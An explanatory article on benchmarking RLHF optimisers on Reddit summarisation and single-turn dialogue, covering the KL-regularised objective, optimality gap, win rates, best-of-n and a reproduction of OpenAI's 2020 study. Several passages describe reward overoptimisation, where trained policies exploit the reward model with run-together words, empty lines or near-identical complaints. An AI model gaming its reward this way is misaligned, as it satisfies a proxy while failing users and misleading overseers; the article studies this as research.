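# Benchmarking RLHF algorithms on summarisation and single-turn dialogue: how to tell whether a method optimises the reward objective

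## The two tasks, the objective and the four things a benchmark can measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Annotators mark the better of two responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its responses highly, while keeping them reasonably close to the language model's earlier output. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked out most of this procedure between 2019 and 2022, and it became a standard stage in building chat assistants.

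The optimisation step leaves the most room for choice. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, was the usual choice at first. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use reinforcement learning, and many other algorithms have followed. Researchers who propose a new algorithm commonly test it on two small tasks, summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit and answering a message from a user. They then report some combination of the score the model reached, how far it moved from its starting point, and how often a judge preferred its responses to a rival's. These figures measure different things, so a method can win the judge's comparisons and still do worse than its rival on the quantity that training is supposed to maximise.

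### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y|x). This makes the model a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. RLHF usually changes the policy in three steps.

The developer first trains a model pretrained on general text to imitate good examples of the task, such as human-written summaries. This step, supervised fine-tuning, produces the *reference policy*, π_ref. Later optimisation starts from this policy, and researchers measure how far the model moves from it.

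Next comes the *reward model*. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Most work on RLHF assumes that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

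Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The reward model typically begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the labelled pairs, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The score is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for human preferences, which would be impractical to collect a million times during training.

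The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention, for instance by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. A reader cannot compare a reward of 2.5 in one paper with a reward of 4 in another unless both papers used the same reward model.

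In the third step, an algorithm such as PPO or DPO changes the policy to raise the reward while keeping the policy from moving too far from π_ref.

### Reddit posts and single messages

The summarisation task is named after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), the tag Reddit users put before a short summary of their own post. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with about 3 million such posts. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and only those with author summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), to reduce the effect of length on judgments of quality. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for validation. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries by how faithfully each would convey the post to someone who could not read it, and the team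 published 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The team avoided news articles, which were the more common test bed for summarisation, because its labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's own reference summary. A model could therefore do very well on news by copying, but copying did badly on Reddit posts.

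The dialogue data, which researchers call Anthropic HH, is noisier. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended text conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two candidate responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counts as the worse of the pair. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The second, for which an early reward model had selected the better candidates, added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third, from models trained with RLHF, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

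Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices on the other. A single figure for "HH" therefore combines two standards, and a judge who looks only for helpfulness applies just one.

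A typical conversation in the dataset contains about four comparisons, so the data must be cut down for use as a single-turn benchmark. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, evaluated on the test conversations with one exchange between user and assistant. No standard fine-tuned model existed for the task, so they made a reference policy by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the responses that crowdworkers had preferred. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use "single-turn dialogue" slightly differently, to mean writing the final response to a conversation, and they started from other models. Two papers that report results on "HH" may therefore have little in common except the source of their data.

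Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) give practical reasons why so much research settled on these two tasks in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, their reproduction of the 2020 summarisation work. RLHF has many small implementation details that can ruin a run, so researchers need to try things quickly, and training on short prompts and responses takes less compute. Summaries are also easier to assess than most model output. A bad summary usually omits something important or makes something up, whereas a judge of several hundred lines of generated code has much more to check. Both tasks have public human labels, so a small group can enter the field at modest cost. Brown and colleagues, who call the two tasks standard benchmarks, trained each of their one-billion-parameter policies in about five hours on four A100 graphics processors. They acknowledge that their models are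 small by current standards and that they have yet to try their method on multi-step reasoning.

### The objective and its best possible value

What the algorithm should maximise, for each prompt, is the *RLHF objective*:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. *KL divergence* is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. A benchmark averages J over many prompts.

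Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

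The KL penalty matters much more in some setups than in others. Huang and colleagues maximised reward minus a KL penalty, with β set to 0.05. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used the same form of objective but set β to 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the initial policy, so the penalty usually subtracted at most 0.1 from the reward. Their objective was therefore very nearly reward alone, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

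For any fixed reward and β, the best policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

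The same formula shows how far any other policy falls short. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this for r in the objective. The average reward becomes β log Z(x) plus β times the average of log(π*/π_ref), and the penalty subtracts β times the average of log(π/π_ref). The two π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

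Nothing in β log Z(x) depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the highest value the objective can take is β log Z(x), which π* attains, and every other policy misses it by

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*)

This shortfall is the *optimality gap*. It uses the divergence from the trained policy to the best policy, which is different from the divergence to the reference policy in the penalty. Korbak and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both derive the result. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole sequences of an agent's states. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same objective and optimum to training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct, and changes only the source of the reward.

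The gap is the natural measure of an optimiser because it doesn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt shifts J by the same amount but leaves the gap unchanged. The gap also isolates one kind of failure. Korbak and colleagues separate defining a target distribution from approximating it, and a project can go wrong at either step. A large gap means that the algorithm failed to approximate its target. The gap doesn't measure whether the target is a good one, so it can't detect a reward model that misjudges what people want.

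Papers seldom report the gap between a policy's J and the optimum, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Researchers can, with some care, approximate Z(x) from samples of the reference policy. Without an estimate, they can still rank two policies, since β log Z(x) cancels when one value of J is subtracted from another. The difference shows which policy is closer to the optimum in this sense and by how much, but not whether both are close to it or far from it. Some of the gap may also be impossible for any algorithm to close, because a network of a given size may be unable to represent π* exactly.

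### PPO and DPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to language, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A second network, the value function, predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. Comparing the outcome with that prediction gives each token an *advantage* A, which is positive if the outcome was better than predicted. The algorithm makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To take several update steps on one batch without changing the policy too much, it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was written, and maximises min(ρA,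 clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage above 1.2 times its old value does not increase this quantity any further. After a few passes over the batch, the updated policy writes a new one. On the robot tasks, the normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping only limits how far the policy moves from its previous version, while the KL penalty, weighted by β, limits how far it moves from the reference policy.

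DPO needs neither fresh responses nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the expression for r above and read it in the other direction: any policy π is the optimal policy for some reward, namely β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Put that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count, and the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can compute directly from labelled pairs:

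−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks in the wrong order. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups DPO and its descendants as "direct alignment algorithms", which take gradient steps on preference data without first training a reward model.

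PPO is an *online* method because it trains on responses sampled from the current policy. DPO in its basic form is *offline* because it trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. This difference makes it harder to test whether each one "optimises the objective". PPO trains on a reward from a separate model, and anyone with that model can recompute it. DPO does not use that model. Its policy implies a reward of its own, the one for which that policy would be optimal, and the two rewards need not agree. Huang and colleagues trained DPO policies and separate reward models on the same TL;DR comparisons in the same order. DPO's implied reward predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the separate reward model at all three model sizes they tried. To compare the algorithms on one scale, an experimenter must choose a reward function and score both policies with it. If the DPO policy then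 scores lower, the cause may be weak optimisation, or successful optimisation of a somewhat different reward.

### An example with three responses

A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Then Z = 0.5 + 0.3e + 0.2e² ≈ 2.79, and the highest attainable value of the objective is log Z ≈ 1.03.

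The table compares four policies. Its last column supposes a judge who always picks the response with the higher reward and splits ties evenly.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | Optimality gap | Win rate against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 29% |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 | 50% |
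| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 65% |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 74% |

The reward and the win rate rise steadily down the table, while the objective rises and then falls. The policy that always gives C has the highest possible reward, but its KL penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats reduces its objective to 0.39, well below the 0.70 of a reference policy with no RLHF. Its win rate against the optimal policy is still about 74%, counting ties as half, because the optimal policy gives A or B 47% of the time and loses, and gives C the other 53% of the time and ties. A noisier judge, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, would lower that win rate to about 64% but rank the two policies in the same order.

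Nothing has gone wrong with the judge here. A pairwise comparison puts no price on KL divergence, and the objective does.

### Four questions

An experiment on TL;DR or HH can measure the objective, the reward-KL frontier, the gold reward, or the policy's win rate under a judge.

The value of the objective is the direct test of an optimiser, but it measures only how much of the available total the algorithm collected for a given reward model and β. The third policy in the table is the best possible one for β = 0.5 but falls 0.18 short of the maximum at β = 1, so objectives from experiments with different values of β are not comparable. The reward alone does not determine the objective either, as the bottom row shows.

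The *reward-KL frontier* is the highest reward a method reaches at each level of KL divergence. To trace it, researchers train a method several times with different coefficients, plot reward against KL for each run, and compare methods at a common *KL budget*. Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO this way, on a third task, writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. With a frontier, researchers don't have to choose a single β, and they can see when a method's reward comes from greater divergence. But the frontier doesn't show where on the curve a particular run will land. In the example, always giving C is on the ideal frontier, because no policy can reach a reward of 2 with less divergence, but its objective at β = 1 is the worst in the table. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 is inside the frontier, because it reaches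 a reward of 1.20 with a divergence of 0.38 nats, while the optimum reaches 1.35 with 0.32. Its objective is still 0.82, more than twice that of always giving C.

The objective and the frontier are both normally computed from the proxy reward, which can be wrong. *Gold reward* is the score from a stronger scorer that stands in for true human preference and that the experimenter hides from the algorithm. Suppose response C reads well but contains a fabrication that the reward model misses, so that the true values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The gold reward is then 0.30 for the reference policy, 0.29 for the exact optimum and 0 for the policy that always gives C. Perfect optimisation has lowered the gold reward very slightly, while every other column of the table is unchanged. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward or human preference falls.

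Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimisation by splitting their existing comparisons into halves, training a reward model on each, and optimising a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used in training giving the higher scores. The team acknowledged that this is only a partial check, because both halves came from the same pool of workers and the two models may make the same errors.

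A *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's response to an opponent's, comes closest to measuring what users care about. The judge may be a person or, far more often in recent work, a language model (an *LLM judge*). A win rate means little unless the opponent is named. On TL;DR, the opponent is usually the summary that the Reddit author wrote. Rafailov and colleagues used the crowdworkers' preferred response on HH, while Brown and colleagues compared their two trained policies with each other. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so a policy can raise its win rate by being slightly better on most prompts, even if it is terrible on a few.

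Win rates diverge from the objective in real experiments too. Two of the one-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats. At a β of 0.05, the KL penalties are roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, yet both runs optimised the objective successfully, ending with higher values than the other runs of their size. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and inspection showed that the policy was running words together without spaces.

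Two methods can also tie on the objective but get different results from an LLM judge. Brown and colleagues found that their algorithm matched PPO on the objective and the frontier but did better with an LLM judge on both tasks, though with only 32 prompts per task. A difference in KL divergence could explain part of such a result. Somewhere between the last two rows of the table is a policy whose objective is exactly 0.70, the same as the reference policy's, but which would beat the reference policy in more than 80% of comparisons. Its KL divergence is much larger, which a frontier plot would show. When the frontiers also coincide, the difference must come from noise, from how each policy spreads its reward across responses, or from qualities that affect the judge's verdict but not the reward model's score.

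## The 2020 summarisation study and its open reproduction

The TL;DR benchmark comes from a study by Stiennon and colleagues, which tested whether a model trained on people's preferences writes better summaries than one trained to imitate people's summaries. They used PPO to train the first model, but did not set out to compare algorithms. Later researchers reused the posts, the human comparisons and the reference summaries to rank optimisers. The exact code matters a great deal for such rankings, because a difference in code can be mistaken for a difference between algorithms.

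### Training and judging the 2020 models

The study's policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and followed the design of GPT-3. Each had a reward model and a value function of the same size. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that about 80 contractors supplied the labels. Before comparing two summaries, contractors wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which revealed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Where it had several, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

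Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds for the reward model, and kept the model that did best on validation data. They did this because they had noticed that the order of the data and the initial weights both affected the result. They then ran PPO for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary of one post, with β set to 0.05. The 6.7B run took about 320 GPU-days.

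The 2020 team also gave the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI's 2019 system had used one network for both the policy and the value function, so updates to the value function could damage the policy early in training. In a direct comparison, PPO with separate networks reached a higher reward than PPO with a shared network.

Labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for the 6.7B policy. These results support the claim that training on preferences worked, but the comparison with supervised learning is not quite even. The preference data took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team could not afford to spend as much on new demonstrations for the supervised models. The supervised models also stored their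 weights at lower numerical precision than the PPO policies did. The team admitted in a footnote that it had forgotten to correct for this, and estimated that the disadvantage was equivalent to less than a 20% difference in model size, too little to explain the result.

Length was a more serious worry. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the policies drifted to the longest length allowed. To separate length from quality, the team fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, which in symbols amounts to:

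log odds(A preferred to B) = s_A − s_B + c log(ℓ_A / ℓ_B)

Here, s is the fitted strength of a policy, ℓ is the length of a summary, and c is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted result for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the 6.7B policy's win rate from 70% to 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

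The regression assumes that length has the same effect whichever policy wrote the summary. It also can't show whether people were right to prefer the longer summaries. The PPO policies improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information they conveyed, and a 45-token summary can convey more of it than a 30-token one. The reward model, however, was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7B reward model gave the improved version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

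### Optimising the reward model until people disagreed

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can be optimised against the reward model before the reward model's scores stop being useful. They trained policies with PPO, varying β so that some could move much further from the reference policy than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit authors. The team used the differences in reward to predict the labellers' preferences, and plotted the predicted and actual preferences against KL divergence.

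Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, according to labellers. With further optimisation, their actual preference fell short of the reward model's prediction and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

The study gives no KL figure for the turning point, but it does locate it by reward. The best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones, and the reward model had very few human examples beyond that level. The study does list KL divergences for three 1.3B policies trained against the same reward model. With β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the divergences were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five.

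The most extreme policy the team printed samples from had reached 250 nats. It wrote nearly the same complaint about every post, in which someone "stubbornly" does something, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the writer wants a change and ends with "pls halp". The team still thought the summaries conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

The list of training data suggests why the reward model failed so badly. It was an earlier version, trained on about three quarters as many comparisons as the final one. The policies that supplied its training summaries were all within 3.2 nats of their own supervised starting points, so at 250 nats it was scoring text unlike any in its training data. The final reward model was also trained on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The study's two main policies were trained against final reward models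 and ended within that range, at 18 nats (1.3B) and 14 nats (6.7B). The turning point therefore depends on the reward model and its training data, and there is no reason to expect it at the same KL in another experiment.

This experiment gives no evidence that PPO is a poor optimiser, since each policy may have been a good solution for the β it was given. A table that reported only reward would rank the policy with the worst summaries first. Overoptimisation isn't limited to learned rewards, as the team saw a similar effect with ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference summary. Because human judgments are expensive, a 2022 study used a synthetic judge instead to trace such curves in more detail.

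### Rebuilding the procedure

OpenAI published its comparisons and the code for running its 1.3B models, but outside researchers found the results hard to reproduce. In 2023, Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's earlier 2019 system and match its learning curves. In 2024, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 summarisation procedure from the paper and the public code. For TL;DR they used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds at each size. They kept OpenAI's β of 0.05 and its one million episodes, but used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for every stage instead of tuning each stage separately. Their paper lists 25 implementation details.

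Several of the details concern how a summary ends. Training programs pad short texts to a common length and leave the padding tokens out of the loss. A common shortcut is to pad with the end-of-text token. The program then leaves the real end-of-text tokens out of the loss too, so the model never learns to stop.

An unfinished summary also has no proper reward, because training used the reward model's output only at the end-of-text token and its outputs elsewhere are not meaningful scores. In the team's example, the final token scores 0.65, while most of the tokens before it score between −2 and −7. The team's solution is the "EOS (end of sequence) trick". The policy always generates 53 tokens (Pythia's equivalent of the 48-token limit in 2020), the program cuts the text at the first end-of-text token, and any summary without one receives a fixed reward of −1.

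That penalty depends on reward normalisation, which sets the average score of human-written summaries to zero. On this scale −1 is a poor score. If the same reward model's scores centred on −5 instead, −1 would be a good score, and the penalty would encourage the policy never to finish its summaries. The zero point is arbitrary and in theory harmless, but it makes a large difference when a program combines the reward with fixed numbers.

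Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token would get a different probability each time the program computed it. PPO's ratio between new and old probabilities would then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty would become unreliable. They also followed the 2020 study in initialising the value function from the reward model, which they argue gives the policy better updates at the beginning.

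The team tested only one of the PPO details, reward whitening, by training with and without it, so the paper doesn't show that all 25 details matter. Whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. With it, the policies won fewer comparisons and wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening apparently lowered the win rate by shortening the summaries. The reasoning for the EOS trick and for separate padding is convincing, but the paper doesn't measure how much worse a run does without them.

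Huang and colleagues also guessed at some details of the original setup. Stiennon and colleagues state in an appendix that PPO used more posts than supervised training did (287,790, less about 5% held out), because it needs no reference summaries. Huang and colleagues instead inferred that PPO had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training, making about eight and a half passes over them. The reproduction still obtained similar trends, so this difference was probably harmless.

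### Results of the reproduction

Larger models did better at every stage, as in the 2020 study. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters nearly 80% of the time. OpenAI's 6.7B policy scored 70%, but with human judges, so the two figures don't show which policy is better. PPO beat the supervised models at every summary length, but its win rate also rose with length, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3.5 favoured long summaries or the longer ones were better.

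The 1B policies are more instructive for benchmarking because they show that equal KL coefficients do not guarantee equal KL. The two overoptimised runs described earlier ended at about 50 and 85 nats, whereas OpenAI's 1.3B policy, with the same β, ended at 18.

One possible reason is the scale of the reward. In the formula for the optimal policy, reward appears only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the reproduction, the reward models' scores on validation summaries had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 at the three sizes. The same β, such as 0.05, therefore constrains the policy less with some reward models than with others, so using one β for all of them doesn't equalise the strength of the penalty.

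The 1B reward models also agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40% of labelled pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8B models and 77% for the 6.9B models. An algorithm that optimises hard against such a reward is likely to lose comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. But low agreement can't be the full explanation, because a later PPO run against a 1B reward model from the same project turned out well.

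### Which PPO?

That later run comes from TRL, a widely used open library for training language models. TRL's PPO is based on the 2024 reproduction, and the test reported in its Hugging Face documentation page, *PPO Trainer*, uses the reproduction's supervised model and reward model. After PPO, GPT-4o mini preferred the 1B policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, up from 33.0% for the supervised model. The page doesn't identify the comparison summaries, which were presumably written by the Reddit posters. Other researchers can check their own 1B PPO baseline against this result. If it uses the same starting models, judge and comparison summaries but barely improves on the supervised model, they should look for a bug before claiming that a new algorithm beats PPO.

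TRL's implementation closely follows the 2024 reproduction but handles the EOS trick differently. It subtracts a penalty from the score of an unfinished summary instead of replacing the score with −1. If the reward model gives an unfinished summary a score of 3 and the penalty is 1, TRL gives a reward of 2, while the 2024 rule gives −1. If the score is −4, TRL gives −5, which is harsher than the 2024 rule. Hugging Face recommends the penalty, but it is off by default. Other defaults suit Reddit summaries. For example, the response length of 53 tokens would cut off many answers in a dialogue experiment.

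The documentation also advises users to watch the RLHF objective, which should keep rising if training works. This is a sensible test of the optimiser, but the objective also kept rising in the two overoptimised 1B runs. To notice overoptimisation, an experimenter needs to look at the reward and the KL divergence, which TRL logs separately, and read some of the summaries.

A weak PPO result is hard to interpret without such information. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the first PPO runs exploited the reward model by producing empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, and KL divergence rose sharply. Training then progressed slowly and the final model did not improve, whereas DPO improved its counterpart. Because of the cost, PPO was tried only on the smaller of the project's models. The result may reflect a practical advantage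 of DPO, which has fewer components that can be set up incorrectly, but it is poor evidence that PPO optimises badly in principle. A faulty treatment of text endings, an overfitted reward model or an unsuitable learning rate could each produce similar symptoms. These results were also ROUGE scores, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 50% of the time on summaries from their PPO policy, no better than chance.

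Researchers had pointed out that PPO's results depend on how it is implemented before the reproduction appeared. The workshop paper *Delve into PPO* is subtitled "Implementation Matters for Stable RLHF", and similar doubts led others to re-run the DPO paper's PPO baseline.

Much later work on TL;DR builds on the reproduction. Brown and colleagues ran their PPO baseline in a modified copy of TRL with its default PPO settings, so the baseline derives from the 2024 code. For its supervised and reward models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) follows what it calls the standard process of a 2024 paper by Huang and co-authors, most likely the reproduction. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses settings that resemble the reproduction's, with Pythia-2.8B models already trained on TL;DR, a million samples and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. *All Roads Lead to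 Likelihood* (2025) also uses Pythia and the same 53-token limit, but it builds on the code of REBEL, a different algorithm.

A shared code base does not make the published win rates comparable. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), for instance, measures PPO's win rate against the supervised model.

| Source | PPO policy | Judge | Opponent | Win rate |
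|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B | Human labellers | Reddit author's summary | 61% |
| OpenAI | 6.7B | Human labellers | Reddit author's summary | 70% (65% at equal length) |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, best run | GPT-3.5 | Reddit author's summary | Nearly 80% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia-1B, two overoptimised runs | GPT-3.5 | Reddit author's summary | Below 20% |
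| Hugging Face | Pythia-1B | GPT-4o mini | Presumably the Reddit author's summary | 64.7% |
| *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-4 | Supervised model | 70.4% |

The supervised model is probably easier to beat, so the 70.4% for Pythia-2.8B may not put it level with OpenAI's 6.7B policy, despite the similar figures. In the TRL test, a 1B supervised model won only a third of its own comparisons.

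## Best-of-n and reward-weighted sampling as reference points

When a PPO run scores badly, the cause may be the algorithm, its settings or a bug. Sampling methods remove most of this uncertainty because they involve no training. They draw several responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model and choose among them. They have no learning rate or value function, so the result depends only on the reference policy, the reward model and one or two settings. If a trained policy gets less reward than a sampling method at the same KL divergence, some of the changes made in training moved it away from the reference policy without raising the reward.

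The simplest such method is best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It takes a lot of compute to deploy, since every answer requires generating n responses, but it can be hard to beat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web. Its best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

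### The KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n

Best-of-n has a further attraction for benchmarking, which is that a short calculation gives its KL divergence and its win rate. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward. For any response, let u be the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores no higher, so that a response of median quality has u = 0.5. If no two draws ever tie, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The best of n draws falls below some level t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Under best-of-n, u therefore has density n uⁿ⁻¹, while under the reference policy its density is 1. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities:

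KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n under best-of-n.

Best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1) when the reward model is the judge. This is because n + 1 samples are drawn in total, n for best-of-n and one for the reference policy, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The win rate would normally be lower with a person or an LLM as the judge, since they will sometimes disagree with the reward model.

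With n = 4, the divergence is log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64 nats and the win rate is 80%. With n = 128, which Rafailov and colleagues used for the dialogue task, the divergence is log 128 − 127/128 ≈ 3.86 nats and the win rate is 99%. Taking 32 times as many samples therefore adds only about three nats. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 samples per prompt, so best-of-n is suitable only for fairly light optimisation.

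Neither formula contains the rewards. Best-of-n uses only their order, so doubling every reward, or moving the high ones closer together without changing their order, leaves its choices unchanged. The policy π* that maximises the RLHF objective also depends on the size of the rewards. The two are still related, because n uⁿ⁻¹ equals n exp((n − 1) log u), which has the form of π* with log u as the reward and β equal to 1/(n − 1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make this connection in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and conclude that best-of-n gives essentially the best possible win rate at each KL divergence.

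Best-of-n is close to optimal in how little KL divergence from the reference policy it needs to reach a given win rate against that policy. When no draws tie in reward, an 80% win rate requires at least 0.62 nats, and best-of-4 reaches it with 0.64. The optimal policy weights the reference policy's responses in proportion to exp(cu), where u is a response's reward quantile under the reference policy and c is about 4.8. Drawing until a response passes a fixed reward threshold is less efficient. To win 80% of comparisons, this method must accept the top 40% of responses, which takes an average of 2.5 draws instead of four but produces a KL divergence of log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats.

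### When the formula overstates the divergence

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Researchers had treated it as the exact value for years and plotted it on the horizontal axis of their reward-KL curves.

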